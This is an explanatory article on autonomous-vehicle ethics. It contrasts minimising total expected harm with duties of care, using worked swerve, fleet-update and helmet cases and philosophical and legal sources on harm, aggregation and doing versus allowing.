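# Minimising expected harm and duties of care in the ethics of autonomous systems

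## What is the conflict between least total harm and care owed to a person?

Autonomous systems are machines that sense their surroundings and act without a person approving each action. Driverless taxis are the best-known example; drones and warehouse vehicles are others. Much of what they do puts people at some risk, and their engineers must program, often years ahead, what the machine will do when every option leaves someone in danger. Most of the literature on this problem concerns cars.

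One approach to designing an autonomous system is to minimise total harm. Another starts from what its makers and operators owe to each person it might hurt. The two usually agree. For example, a car that stops for a pedestrian satisfies both. They conflict when the least harmful action shifts danger from one person to another.

### Least total harm, and reasonable care

An action's expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over outcomes and people. If an action carries a one in a hundred chance of killing one person and a one in fifty chance of killing another, its expected harm is 0.03 deaths. Under the expected-harm rule, the system chooses the available action with the lowest total. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes much the same procedure for automated cars and credits it with two advantages.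 Investigators can trace the calculation after a crash, and the rule always yields an action, whereas fixed prohibitions may conflict.

The rule depends on aggregation, which means adding up the harms to different people so that gains to some can outweigh a loss to another. It fits with consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Deontologists often describe this view using constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, even to prevent greater harm to others.

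Public policy tends to start from total harm. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that the German ethics code for automated driving opens with the aim of improving safety for all road users and makes a licence conditional on the promise of at least some reduction in harm.

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to injure people whom one's conduct could foreseeably harm. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them this duty and breached it. The existence of the duty is rarely disputed in road cases. *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, 2019) notes that under long-settled common law, anyone who drives owes a duty of care to other road users. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, a chapter on how negligence law fits automated vehicles,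 quotes an Australian law reform report that measures breach against "the ordinary and reasonable road user".

Reasonable care does not guarantee safety. A driver who was attentive, kept to a sensible speed and braked at once may still kill someone who ran out from between parked cars, but has probably not breached their duty of care.

The moral duty of care has much the same content as the legal one, but it does not depend on a court's ruling. It is a directed duty, which means that one party owes it to a particular person and wrongs that person by breaching it. Some directed duties, such as a bus company's duty to its passengers, are also special duties, which arise from a relationship. The expected-harm rule does not consider to whom a duty is owed. It only weighs increases in some people's risk against decreases in other people's. Under a duty of care, whether each person received the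 care they were due is a separate question, and a good result for one person does not obviously settle it for another.

### Who bears the duty

A car's behaviour can honour or breach duties that its designers and operators bear, even if the car has no duties of its own. Similarly, when a lift's cable snaps, the firm that skipped the inspection may well have wronged the people inside, though the lift has not. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, writes of the car's responsibilities but explains in a note that this is shorthand: the car has no true agency, and programmers should build it with those responsibilities in mind.

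In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose a legal fiction called the "computer driver". A court could find the computer driver negligent whenever it drove with less care than an attentive and unimpaired human driver would in similar circumstances, a standard Koopman and Widen describe in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*. The fiction gives the court a familiar standard for judging the behaviour without settling any question about machine minds.

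Moving the duty back to the designers changes how much we can excuse. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, takes up a point from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids that a human driver in an emergency makes a snap judgement, for which the law allows some leniency. The designers of an automated car make their decision in a lab or a meeting before the first production model leaves the factory, and it then applies to every car of that design.

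### Two cases

The numbers in both cases below are invented so that the arithmetic is easy to check and it is clear which option has the lower total. Only deaths count toward the total, and each counts the same.

In the swerve case, a pedestrian steps out without warning in front of an automated car carrying one passenger. A cyclist is riding lawfully in the next lane. The car can brake in its lane or swerve towards the cyclist.

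| Risk of death | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0.25 |
| Passenger | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total expected deaths | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Under the expected-harm rule, the car should swerve. Swerving lowers the pedestrian's risk of death by 0.38 and raises the cyclist's by 0.25 and the passenger's by 0.02, a net saving of 0.11 expected deaths. But the cyclist is what the literature calls an uninvolved person, someone who is in no danger unless the system acts to move the danger to her. The case isolates the act of drawing such a person in. The designers owe care to all three people. Care for the pedestrian plainly includes braking as hard as possible, but it is disputed whether it also includes steering at somebody else.

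In the software update case, a company can install new driving software across a whole fleet. The update would change the number of deaths per year as follows.

| Group | Size | Deaths before | Deaths after | Risk per 100,000 before | Risk per 100,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 1,000,000 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Pedestrians | 800,000 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Cyclists | 100,000 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
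| Total | 1,900,000 | 12 | 9 | | |

The update results in three fewer deaths each year but doubles a cyclist's risk. Treating the groups as separate is a simplification, since most people who cycle also walk. No car is steered at a particular person. Cyclists ran some risk before the update, nobody can say in advance which of them will die because of it, and it may be impossible to say afterwards. The case isolates the distribution of risk between groups. Cyclists already had the highest risk, at four times that of pedestrians, and after the update their risk is nearly eleven times that of pedestrians.

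A total doesn't show this kind of shift in risk between groups. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites an insurance-industry finding that Waymo's robotaxis had roughly 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. That is a large improvement if the finding holds up, but the remaining crashes could be divided in almost any way among occupants, pedestrians and cyclists. Koopman and Widen object to relying on net risk for this reason. Their conditions for an acceptably safe vehicle include a better overall record than human drivers, but they list separate conditions for negligent driving and the transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups. The update in the invented case improves the overall record but still moves risk onto cyclists.

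### Do such conflicts occur?

Davnall denies that a real car would face anything like the swerve case, at least in a form that designers could act on. A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, because friction is stronger between surfaces that are stationary relative to each other. She argues that braking and steering share this limited grip, since a car can change its motion only through the patches of rubber touching the road. A car that swerves while braking at the limit will therefore skid. If it eases off the brakes to leave some grip for steering, any collision will happen at a higher speed.

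Higher impact speeds and skids are both dangerous. Davnall cites crash research in which a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. A skid can turn into a spin, and the car may then not hit squarely, so its front end can't protect pedestrians and occupants as designed. Davnall puts a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact at 3% if the car is hit from the front and 25% if it is hit on the driver's side.

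To justify a swerve, the system would also need good evidence that the people in its path stand to lose much more than those beside it. Its sensors view a crowd from the side, so they cannot count the people at the back, and they cannot detect frailty hidden by clothing. Children in the road may leap back towards the pavement just as the car swerves that way. The car may not even be able to measure how much grip the next few metres of tarmac will give.

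In the swerve case, swerving has the lower total expected harm only while the cyclist's risk stays below 0.36. If the system estimates that risk at 0.25 but it is really 0.40, because the road is damp or the cyclist flinches, braking is the better choice even by the expected-harm rule. Davnall sees no conflict between duty and least total harm in emergencies of this kind, because the emergency stop that road law expects is also the least risky thing to do.

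Davnall acknowledges that her proof assumes a well-maintained car that will hit something whichever way it goes, and that neither of the things it might hit is a road vehicle. A bicycle in a traffic lane is arguably a road vehicle, though the reasoning about grip does not depend on what is in the next lane. Cases with several vehicles are much less clear-cut. If a lorry veers head-on towards the car, braking barely softens the impact, and Davnall accepts that mounting a low kerb and then stopping might be safer. For such cases, she claims only that an emergency-stop policy is good enough to be worth considering.

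Reported incidents include Waymo cars both braking and swerving. In January 2026 one hit a child who stepped out from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* gives the company's account, in which the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact and the child had minor injuries. This is roughly what Davnall would hope for from her policy. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* describes footage of a car swerving to miss a person who had fallen off a scooter into the road, and 6abc's *Waymo self-driving taxi avoids crash on California highway, dashcam video shows* (2026) describes another steering around a car that had crashed and stopped across a Los Angeles freeway. Waymo's co-CEO posted both videos, so they are not a random sample, and neither car is reported to have moved towards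 anyone who was then hurt. The videos count against a rule that cars should never swerve, but they are not evidence that a car has ever had to choose between two people.

Braking can also injure people. Engadget cites a report, based on workplace-safety data, that test drivers at Waymo and its competitor Zoox suffered sprains and whiplash after sudden stops. The passenger's 0.01 in the swerve case therefore represents a real risk.

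Lawlor agrees with Davnall that the car should stay in its lane when swerving would endanger others, but for a different reason. In one of his examples, a motorcyclist carrying a passenger jumps a red light in front of an automated car, which can brake and hit the motorcycle or swerve and hit a cyclist in the cycle lane. Lawlor holds that the motorcyclist was responsible for keeping the passenger safe, and that the car's responsibility is to avoid endangering the cyclist. Better sensors and maps would weaken Davnall's argument against swerving but not Lawlor's, which doesn't depend on gaps in the car's information.

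### Whether simplified cases matter

Many critics think that if cases like these never happen, philosophers should stop discussing them. They usually object to the trolley problem, the long-running puzzle about when one may kill one person to save several. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* calls its arrival in debates about autonomous cars a "death knell" for serious conversation.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that the inference needs the extra premise that a case is relevant only if cars will encounter it. He thinks this premise is false and draws a parallel with physics. The ideal gas law describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law describes how real gases behave across a broad range of conditions. Simplified moral cases are similarly supposed to show which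 features of an act bear on whether it is permissible.

Keeling's own example has a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could brake, in which case the motorcycle kills the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which kills him but deflects the motorcycle. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit the motorcyclist. Keeling assumes that braking is permissible, and concludes that something besides the amount of harm matters. His argument does not depend on how often such cases occur.

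The parallel with gases is weaker than it looks, because physicists can measure where the gas law fails, but there is no comparable way to check whether a judgement about a simplified case still holds in a realistic one. Keeling claims only a "not unreasonable hope" that it does. He also accepts that giving a car such cases as instructions for crashing would assume knowledge that the car does not have. The cases help to work out what matters before engineers decide how to build for it.

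Keeling and Davnall disagree mainly about risk. Keeling argues that we must settle what is valuable before we can calculate an expected value, so we may study outcomes as if they were certain and add the probabilities later. Davnall thinks outcomes and probabilities cannot be separated. City planners who approve a new stadium know that building work carries a small risk of death. They are deciding how much to spend on safety procedures, not whether to trade a life for some sport, and that decision cannot be studied with the risk removed. She seems right about the stadium, but her objection is weaker against the swerve case, which includes probabilities from the start. That case is still unrealistic in assuming that the probabilities are known.

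Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, makes a complaint that bears directly on duties of care. Teachers who present the trolley problem ask students to set aside who is legally or morally responsible for what, which nobody can do after a real crash. One of his examples is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an experimental Uber car struck as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Her death raised questions of responsibility at once, and nothing in his account involves a choice between victims. Nyholm still thinks it is worth comparing real crashes with the trolley problem, because listing the differences helps show what matters in the crashes. Lawlor goes further and says that the whole method is to change a single feature between two cases and see whether the verdict changes. That is a fair defence of the swerve case as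 long as it includes the details that trolley cases usually leave out, such as the cyclist's lawful place in her lane.

### Risk on an ordinary trip

The argument about emergencies does not cover most driving. Goodall observes that a car's position in its lane, the space it leaves around a pedestrian and its distance from the vehicle ahead all carry some risk of a crash. Speed also matters, because a pedestrian's chance of dying rises steeply with it. Human drivers make these choices loosely and inconsistently. Once the choices are written into software, Goodall argues, any imbalance in crash risk produces a corresponding imbalance in actual crashes.

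*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a paper on how automated cars plan their movements, finds that the risk a car's system estimates generally differs from the risk from the standpoint of other road users. Minimising the car's estimate may even increase the risk from their standpoint.

Goodall's best example comes from a 2014 patent. An automated car is in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise net safety, it moves away from the truck and closer to the small car, presumably because a collision with the small car would be less severe. There is no emergency, and the difference in risk on any single trip is tiny. Over millions of miles, Goodall expects truck drivers to have slightly fewer crashes than the drivers of small cars, none of whom agreed to the exchange. He thinks this may well be legal but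 seems unfair. A fleet that drove this way would put the software update case into practice, with people in small cars in place of the cyclists.

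## What does it mean to minimise expected harm?

To compare its options, a car that follows the expected-harm rule needs one number for each of them. The number for an action *a* is

EH(a) = Σᵢ Σₒ P(o | a) × hᵢ(o)

where *o* is a possible outcome, *i* is a person, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the action, and hᵢ(o) is the harm to that person if the outcome occurs. With a death counted as 1, the formula gives the swerve case's totals of 0.41 for braking and 0.30 for swerving.

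*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) set out an early version of the formula. Goodall knew of no earlier published work on how highly automated cars should crash. The formula multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It has no separate term for people, so "severity" already combines the harms to everyone involved. In one example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past, which will probably cause a severe crash but might avoid any crash if the bus corrects its course. Goodall thought the hardest technical problem was working out the options, outcomes and probabilities, and the hardest moral problem was determining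 severity.

### Choices the designer has to make

The swerve and software update cases count only deaths. A designer could add injuries, damage to property or even delay, but would then need an exchange rate between these harms and deaths. The US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015 that analysts value a prevented death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. At those rates, saving ten million people a little over four minutes each is worth as much as preventing one death.

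The weight given to injuries can change what the car does. Suppose that braking in the swerve case also carries a 0.40 chance of seriously injuring the pedestrian without killing him, while swerving carries a 0.60 chance of injuring the cyclist in this way and a 0.20 chance of injuring the passenger. If a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death, the expected harm is 0.45 for braking and 0.38 for swerving, so the car should still swerve. If it counts as half a death, the expected harm is 0.61 for braking and 0.70 for swerving, so the car should brake. The choice changes when a serious injury counts as 0.275 of a death, and the designer cannot learn from crash data whether the correct weight is above or below that figure.

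Minimising expected harm also requires deciding whose harm counts, and whether everyone's counts equally. Goodall thought that ethics would probably require valuing everyone equally, but noted that manufacturers have a reason to favour the people who buy their cars. In the swerve case, a modest bias towards the passenger makes no difference, because he would have to count for more than six and a half other people before the car braked to protect him. With other numbers, a much smaller bias could change what the car does.

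The probabilities come from crash records, models of how people move and live sensor data, and each of these can be misleading. Goodall describes a Virginia Tech project that fitted ordinary cars with recording devices. Some drivers approached a stopped queue at high speed and then cut into an empty turning lane, which was safe but often looked identical to a near-crash in the sensor data. To tell them apart, the researchers had to watch video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm. An autonomous car that meets such a driver has to estimate the probability of a collision, and its estimate may depend on whether its programmers thought safe manoeuvres or near-crashes were more common.

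### Why harm needs a baseline

The term hᵢ(o) also needs a definition. To harm someone is roughly to make them worse off, so the definition must specify what they are worse off than. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a man who considers giving his friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that the man harmed him. A customer in the United States who leaves no tip also withholds a benefit, but the waiter depends on tips and nearly always gets one, so it sounds natural to call this harm. In much of Europe it would not. The cases differ in what the affected person could reasonably expect.

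Minimising expected harm would be the same as maximising expected wellbeing if harm were just the badness of an outcome, but the two can differ when harm is measured against a baseline. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares a medicine that keeps a patient stable at half of full health with an operation that either cures or kills. Suppose the operation has a 10% risk of death. If the baseline is full health, the medicine does 0.5 units of harm and the operation does an expected 0.1, so a doctor minimising expected harm should operate. If the patient has lived with the medicine for years and the baseline is the half-health she is used to, the medicine does no harm and the operation does an expected 0.05, so the doctor should not operate.

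### Two definitions of harm

The baseline in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) is a default action that the designer names, such as giving no treatment. The definition of harm is counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happened with what would have happened under the default. The harm of an action is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default. If they would have been worse off, the harm is zero and the difference counts as a benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected wellbeing, so someone who maximises expected wellbeing will accept any extra harm that brings slightly more benefit. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract an additional penalty, the expected harm multiplied by a number λ that represents how averse the designer is to causing harm.

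The rival definition of Beckers and colleagues uses a baseline level of wellbeing called the default utility. An action harms someone if it leaves them below this level and if choosing it, rather than some available alternative, caused them to have this outcome instead of a better one. Their notion of cause is broader than "it would not have happened otherwise". In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everybody in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so they are no worse off than if the drone had done nothing. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, and ask what would have happened without the bomb. The refugees would have lived, so by their definition the drone harmed them. An extended definition from Richens and colleagues can give the same result, but the person building the model must choose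 which causal paths to include.

Both teams analyse a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 20% of patients die, so a rule that counts only deaths ranks the treatments equally. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

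On their definition, when the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of patients.

Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default utility and compare each option with all the others. Treatment 2 now harms all of the 20% of patients it kills, because it causes their deaths, even if the disease would have killed some of them later. After Treatment 1, 20% of patients die. If the effects of the treatments are independent, 80% of these patients would have survived under Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients. The same method applies to withholding treatment. Half of untreated patients die, and one treatment or the other would have saved 92% of them, so doing nothing harms 0.5 × 0.92 = 46% of patients.

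| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Patients harmed, counterfactual definition | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, causal definition | 46% | 16% | 20% |

Both definitions favour Treatment 1 over Treatment 2, but they differ on doing nothing. The counterfactual definition can never count the default action, here doing nothing, as harmful. Beckers and colleagues object that if Treatment 2 were the only alternative, a doctor who minimised harm would withhold it and let half the patients die instead of a fifth. The objection is weaker against what Richens and colleagues actually recommend, which is to balance harm against wellbeing. Withholding Treatment 2 means 30 fewer survivors and 10 fewer harms per hundred patients, so it is preferred only if λ, the weight on harm, is above 3. However, Richens and colleagues think large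 values suit medicine, and they try 10 and 100 when choosing doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. The penalty looks sensible in that study, because in their model a slightly lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect.

Richens and colleagues object that the causal definition can attribute harm to harmless actions and is impractical to compute for anything but simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the computation is hard in the worst case but expect real models to be small. Their definition also leaves the designer to choose the default utility and the list of alternatives. They describe a car that finds a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, when its human driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the collision would have. If the only alternative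 was to carry on, the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. If the car could also have alerted him, and he is right that he would have steered round the obstacle, it harmed him without that excuse. Beckers and colleagues think it useful enough to show exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, and do not try to settle who is right.

In the swerve case, which action is less harmful can depend on the definition. If harm is measured against a default action, and that action is braking, then braking harms nobody, whatever happens to the pedestrian. Swerving does at least 0.27 expected deaths' worth of harm to the cyclist and passenger, so braking is less harmful. Under the causal definition, with survival as the default utility, braking does at least 0.38 expected deaths' worth of harm to the pedestrian, who would probably have lived if the car had swerved. Swerving does at most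 0.30 to everyone combined, so swerving is less harmful.

(These figures are only bounds because the table gives each person's risk under each action separately. An exact answer would require knowing how often the same person would die under both, and crash statistics do not record what would have happened to a victim if the car had done something else.)

Much of the moral conclusion therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Someone who makes the emergency stop the default has already assumed that the pedestrian has no claim to a swerve, which is the point in dispute. From here on, harm in the swerve case again means deaths, measured against a baseline of survival.

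### Adding harm across people

Even with an agreed measure of harm to one person, the formula has to combine the harms to many people. *Quantifying Harm* argues that adding up each person's expected harm can give unacceptable answers. Suppose two policies for a population of 100,000 each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people. Under the first, the victims are effectively chosen by lottery. Under the second, they all come from one identifiable group; Beckers and colleagues use the example of poor African Americans. The total harm is 1,000 units either way, so the expected-harm rule ranks the policies equally. But the first policy gives everyone a 1% risk, while the second, if the group has 10,000 members, gives each member a 10% risk and everyone else none.

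A policy that is certain to harm one named person has a total expected harm of 1, and so does a policy that gives each of 100,000 people a one in 100,000 chance of the same harm. Beckers and colleagues cite a long line of psychological research in which people find it especially troubling to concentrate all the risk on one victim.

Another difficulty arises when harms differ greatly in size. Beckers and colleagues borrow the philosopher Alastair Norcross's comparison of one premature death with five million moderate headaches. If a headache is a millionth as bad as a death, the headaches are five times worse in total. Norcross thinks most people would say the death is worse however many headaches there are. Yet they would see nothing wrong with five million people each driving to a pharmacy for headache pills, even if each trip carried a one in a million risk of death and five of them could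 be expected to die. They would also be more alarmed if a poisonous gas exposed five million people to that same risk than if one person died. Together, these judgements seem to imply that the death is worse than the headaches, the headaches are at least as bad as the risk, and the risk is worse than the death.

Beckers and colleagues try to avoid the circularity with probability weighting, which replaces each probability in the formula with the weight that people give it. People treat the familiar risk of driving as almost zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, so the two risks count differently although their probabilities are equal. This plausibly explains the judgements, but it is less convincing as advice, since five people can be expected to die in both cases. If it is reasonable to let people drive to the pharmacy, it is also reasonable to accept some deaths in order to relieve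 enough headaches, which counts in favour of adding up harms.

The trouble with weighting is clearer in Beckers and colleagues' example of a manufacturer choosing how fast its cars should drive. A trip at the speed limit has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash, and a trip at 80% of the limit has half that chance. Most buyers prefer the faster car even when they know these numbers. Beckers and colleagues show that the formula also favours the faster car if a chance of one in two million counts as zero. Ignoring such a chance may be reasonable for one driver on one trip. But a manufacturer whose cars make a billion trips should expect 1,000 fatal crashes at the limit and 500 at the lower speed, and it can hardly treat the extra 500 as nothing. Beckers and colleagues say that a policymaker must weigh how people do respond to risk against how they ought to. They also cite research by the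 psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer on Americans whose exaggerated fear of another attack after September 11, 2001 led them to drive instead of fly, which caused more deaths overall.

Two other alternatives concern who bears the harm. The designer can list groups in advance and add a fixed penalty whenever the average harm to one of them exceeds the population's average by a set margin, a kind of fairness term discussed in a later section. Or the designer can choose the baseline for measuring harm more carefully. In the standard example, a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. Adding up lives favours killing him. If the baseline for each person is their current state of health, killing him harms him and letting the patients die harms nobody. This result is welcome, but it depends on treating the patients' existing illness as their baseline.

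### The case for the rule

The strongest argument for the expected-harm rule in its plain form is that it treats everyone's life as equally important. In the swerve case, a designer who has the car brake must explain to the pedestrian why a 0.38 increase in his risk of death mattered less than a 0.25 increase in the cyclist's. The designer may have a good explanation, but it must rest on something other than the importance of their lives.

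The rule also saves lives. In a thousand emergencies like the swerve case, braking would kill about 400 pedestrians and 10 passengers, while swerving would kill about 20 pedestrians, 250 cyclists and 30 passengers. If the estimates are right, swerving would cause 110 fewer deaths, so people who did not know whether they would be the pedestrian, the cyclist or the passenger might agree to the rule in advance. In the software update case, the company that declines the update chooses three extra deaths every year.

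A car that only tries to avoid crashes has no basis for choosing when every trajectory leads to casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues borrow the term "implicit ethical agent" for this kind of machine, whose designers constrain it to avoid bad outcomes without giving it any way to compare them. The formula gives the car a way to compare the trajectories and choose one.

Finally, people can inspect the assumptions. If a manufacturer counts a serious injury as a tenth of a death, or the car's passenger as two people, a regulator can find the number and object to it. This advantage applies only to cars that compute expected harm, since a car that has learned to drive from examples may contain no such number. Goodall worried that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own occupants in a neural network, where only long-term crash trends would reveal it.

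In 2014 Goodall proposed a three-phase approach intended to combine the benefits of both methods. In the first phase, carmakers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would agree on open rules for minimising total damage. The rules would treat any injury as better than a death and property damage as better than an injury, and would give vulnerable road users the most protection. Where two options led to similar injuries, a numerical measure would decide, perhaps starting from the estimates that doctors use to allocate organs. If the rules conflicted or did not cover a situation, the car would brake and evade. In the second phase, once the software existed, a neural network would learn from people's ratings of real and simulated crashes, with the original rules limiting what it could do. In the last phase, the system would explain its decisions in ordinary language. Goodall did not think that minimising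 damage was enough on its own, partly because of a case about motorcycle helmets.

### The helmet example

In a case that the philosopher Patrick Lin helped to make well known, an automated car is about to crash and can hit only one of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. Suppose that being hit would kill the helmeted rider with probability 0.3 and the other rider with probability 0.5. Under the expected-harm rule, the car should steer into the helmeted rider.

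This rider is now in danger because she took care. Goodall notes that the rule would similarly target cars with better safety ratings, so people who paid for protection would be hit instead of those who did not. He expects many people to find this unfair. When the robotics news site Robohub polled its readers on the helmet case, respondents preferred that the car choose at random. The poll is weak evidence about the wider public, but the preference is striking because choosing at random raises the expected deaths per crash from 0.3 to 0.4.

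A consequentialist can reply that this calculation should cover the whole policy, not just one crash. Rule consequentialism holds that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general adoption would have the best consequences. If cars that had to choose whom to hit steered towards riders wearing helmets, some riders might stop wearing them and then die in ordinary crashes. A policy of ignoring helmets could therefore save more lives overall, even though more people would die in the rare crashes where the car has to choose.

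That depends on the numbers. Suppose that a million riders wear helmets, that a helmet lowers a rider's yearly risk of death in ordinary crashes from 80 in 100,000 to 50, and that cars face this choice a hundred times a year. Compared with choosing at random, always hitting the helmeted rider would save ten lives a year. But if about 33,000 riders, only one in thirty, stopped wearing helmets in response, ten more would die in ordinary crashes each year, cancelling the gain.

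But riders who knew these figures would have no reason to take their helmets off. Aiming at helmeted riders would kill 30 of the million each year, or 3 in 100,000. A rider who took her helmet off would avoid that risk but accept one ten times as large. The incentive is strong only if such crashes are common, which nobody expects, or if riders exaggerate a new and frightening risk, as the travellers did after September 11. They might well exaggerate it, but if they did not, rule consequentialism would require the car to aim at the helmeted rider, who would have the same complaint as before.

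The reply also fails when people cannot change the feature that the car responds to. Goodall quotes crash research by Leonard Evans, which found that among drivers in otherwise similar collisions, a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that could recognise faces and was programmed to minimise deaths would, other things being equal, hit a young man rather than a woman or an older person. Young men cannot change their age or sex to avoid this, so the policy creates no harmful incentive that would count against it.

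The rule consequentialist has a better argument from predictability. Other road users can anticipate a car's movements more easily if it always brakes in its lane than if its path depends on a guess about somebody's age. People might also refuse to share the road with cars that sorted them by age, which would delay a technology that could save many more lives than the sorting would. Both are good reasons to leave information like age out of the formula. But they are reasons about everyone's safety and convenience, and they would no longer hold if the public got used to the practice.

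Counting the effects of incentives can even favour a policy because it is unfair. The software update doubles the risk to cyclists, and some of them may switch to travelling by car. After the update, a cyclist's yearly risk of death is 4 in 100,000 and a car occupant's is 0.2 in 100,000. If 10,000 cyclists switched, there would be about 0.4 fewer deaths a year, leaving aside what they lost in exercise and enjoyment. On a count of deaths alone, deterring people from cycling would be a further point in the update's favour.

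## Why might the least harmful choice wrong someone?

A patient choosing between a treatment with a 41% risk of death and one with a 30% risk will normally take the safer one. These percentages match the totals for braking and swerving in the swerve case, but there the risk is divided among different people. Swerving lowers the pedestrian's risk of death by 38 percentage points and raises the cyclist's by 25, and the cyclist gets nothing in return.

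In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims for the greatest total wellbeing, ignores the separateness of persons. One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because she gets both. Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society as if it were one person. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick added that when one person bears a loss for another's benefit, no larger being enjoys the overall gain. He treated rights as what he called "side constraints". Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, explains that a side constraint takes priority over the greater good rather than being weighed against it, so people may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect the constraint.

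The separateness of persons does not by itself determine what the car should do. The pedestrian is a separate person too, and if the car brakes, the cyclist's safety does not compensate him. A consequentialist can accept that nobody is compensated and conclude that the car should prevent the larger loss. To show that swerving wrongs the cyclist, a deontologist has to identify something objectionable about how the car would harm her.

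### Injuring and failing to help

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, introduced the case that became the trolley problem. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. Foot compared the driver to a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think that the driver should steer towards the one man but are appalled at the idea of the judge framing the innocent man, although both choices would sacrifice one life to save five.

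Her explanation was that duties not to injure people ("negative" duties) are stronger than duties to help them ("positive" duties), even when the duty to help is very strict. A parent, for example, may not commit murder to feed starving children. The judge would injure one man to help five, whereas the driver will injure somebody whichever track he takes, so he should do the least injury he can. Numbers also count when only help is at stake. Doctors with a scarce drug should use it to save five patients who each need a fifth of the dose, even if a sixth patient who needs all of it will die. But they may not kill someone to make a medicine from his body.

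If the braking car counts as injuring the pedestrian, its makers face two negative duties, and Foot's principle favours swerving because it does less expected injury. If the braking car only fails to save him, the principle counts against swerving, because that would injure the cyclist in order to help someone else. So the verdict depends on whether we can distinguish doing harm from allowing it when a moving vehicle causes the harm either way.

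Foot described allowing as a failure to intervene in a sequence already under way, as when someone leaves a tap dripping. In a 2008 article that Kamm quotes, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a driver whose brakes fail with five people ahead. He could steer right and kill one person, or steer left and kill himself. If he just takes his hands off the wheel, he runs the five down, and Thomson says that he "cannot at all plausibly insist that he merely lets them die", even though the car was already heading towards them. She had already noted in *The Trolley Problem* (1985) that a trolley driver can kill five people by "just sitting there, doing nothing", and admitted that it is hard to say what makes this a killing.

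Kamm raises the possibility that a driver who lets a runaway trolley continue only lets the people ahead die at that moment, and counts as their killer because he set it going earlier. This is less plausible for the car in the swerve case, because its software controls the steering and brakes throughout. Keeping the wheels straight is as much a command as turning them. Braking is also an action, since a car that did nothing would hit the pedestrian at full speed.

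Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, argue that someone who writes a crash algorithm is more like a bystander than a driver. The designer isn't in the car but, unlike a bystander, helped to put it on the road. Kamm's example of a driver who is thrown clear of his trolley and lands beside a switch may be a closer comparison. If he leaves the switch alone, he lets five people die, but he will also have killed them by setting the trolley going. Kamm thinks he may turn the trolley towards one person.

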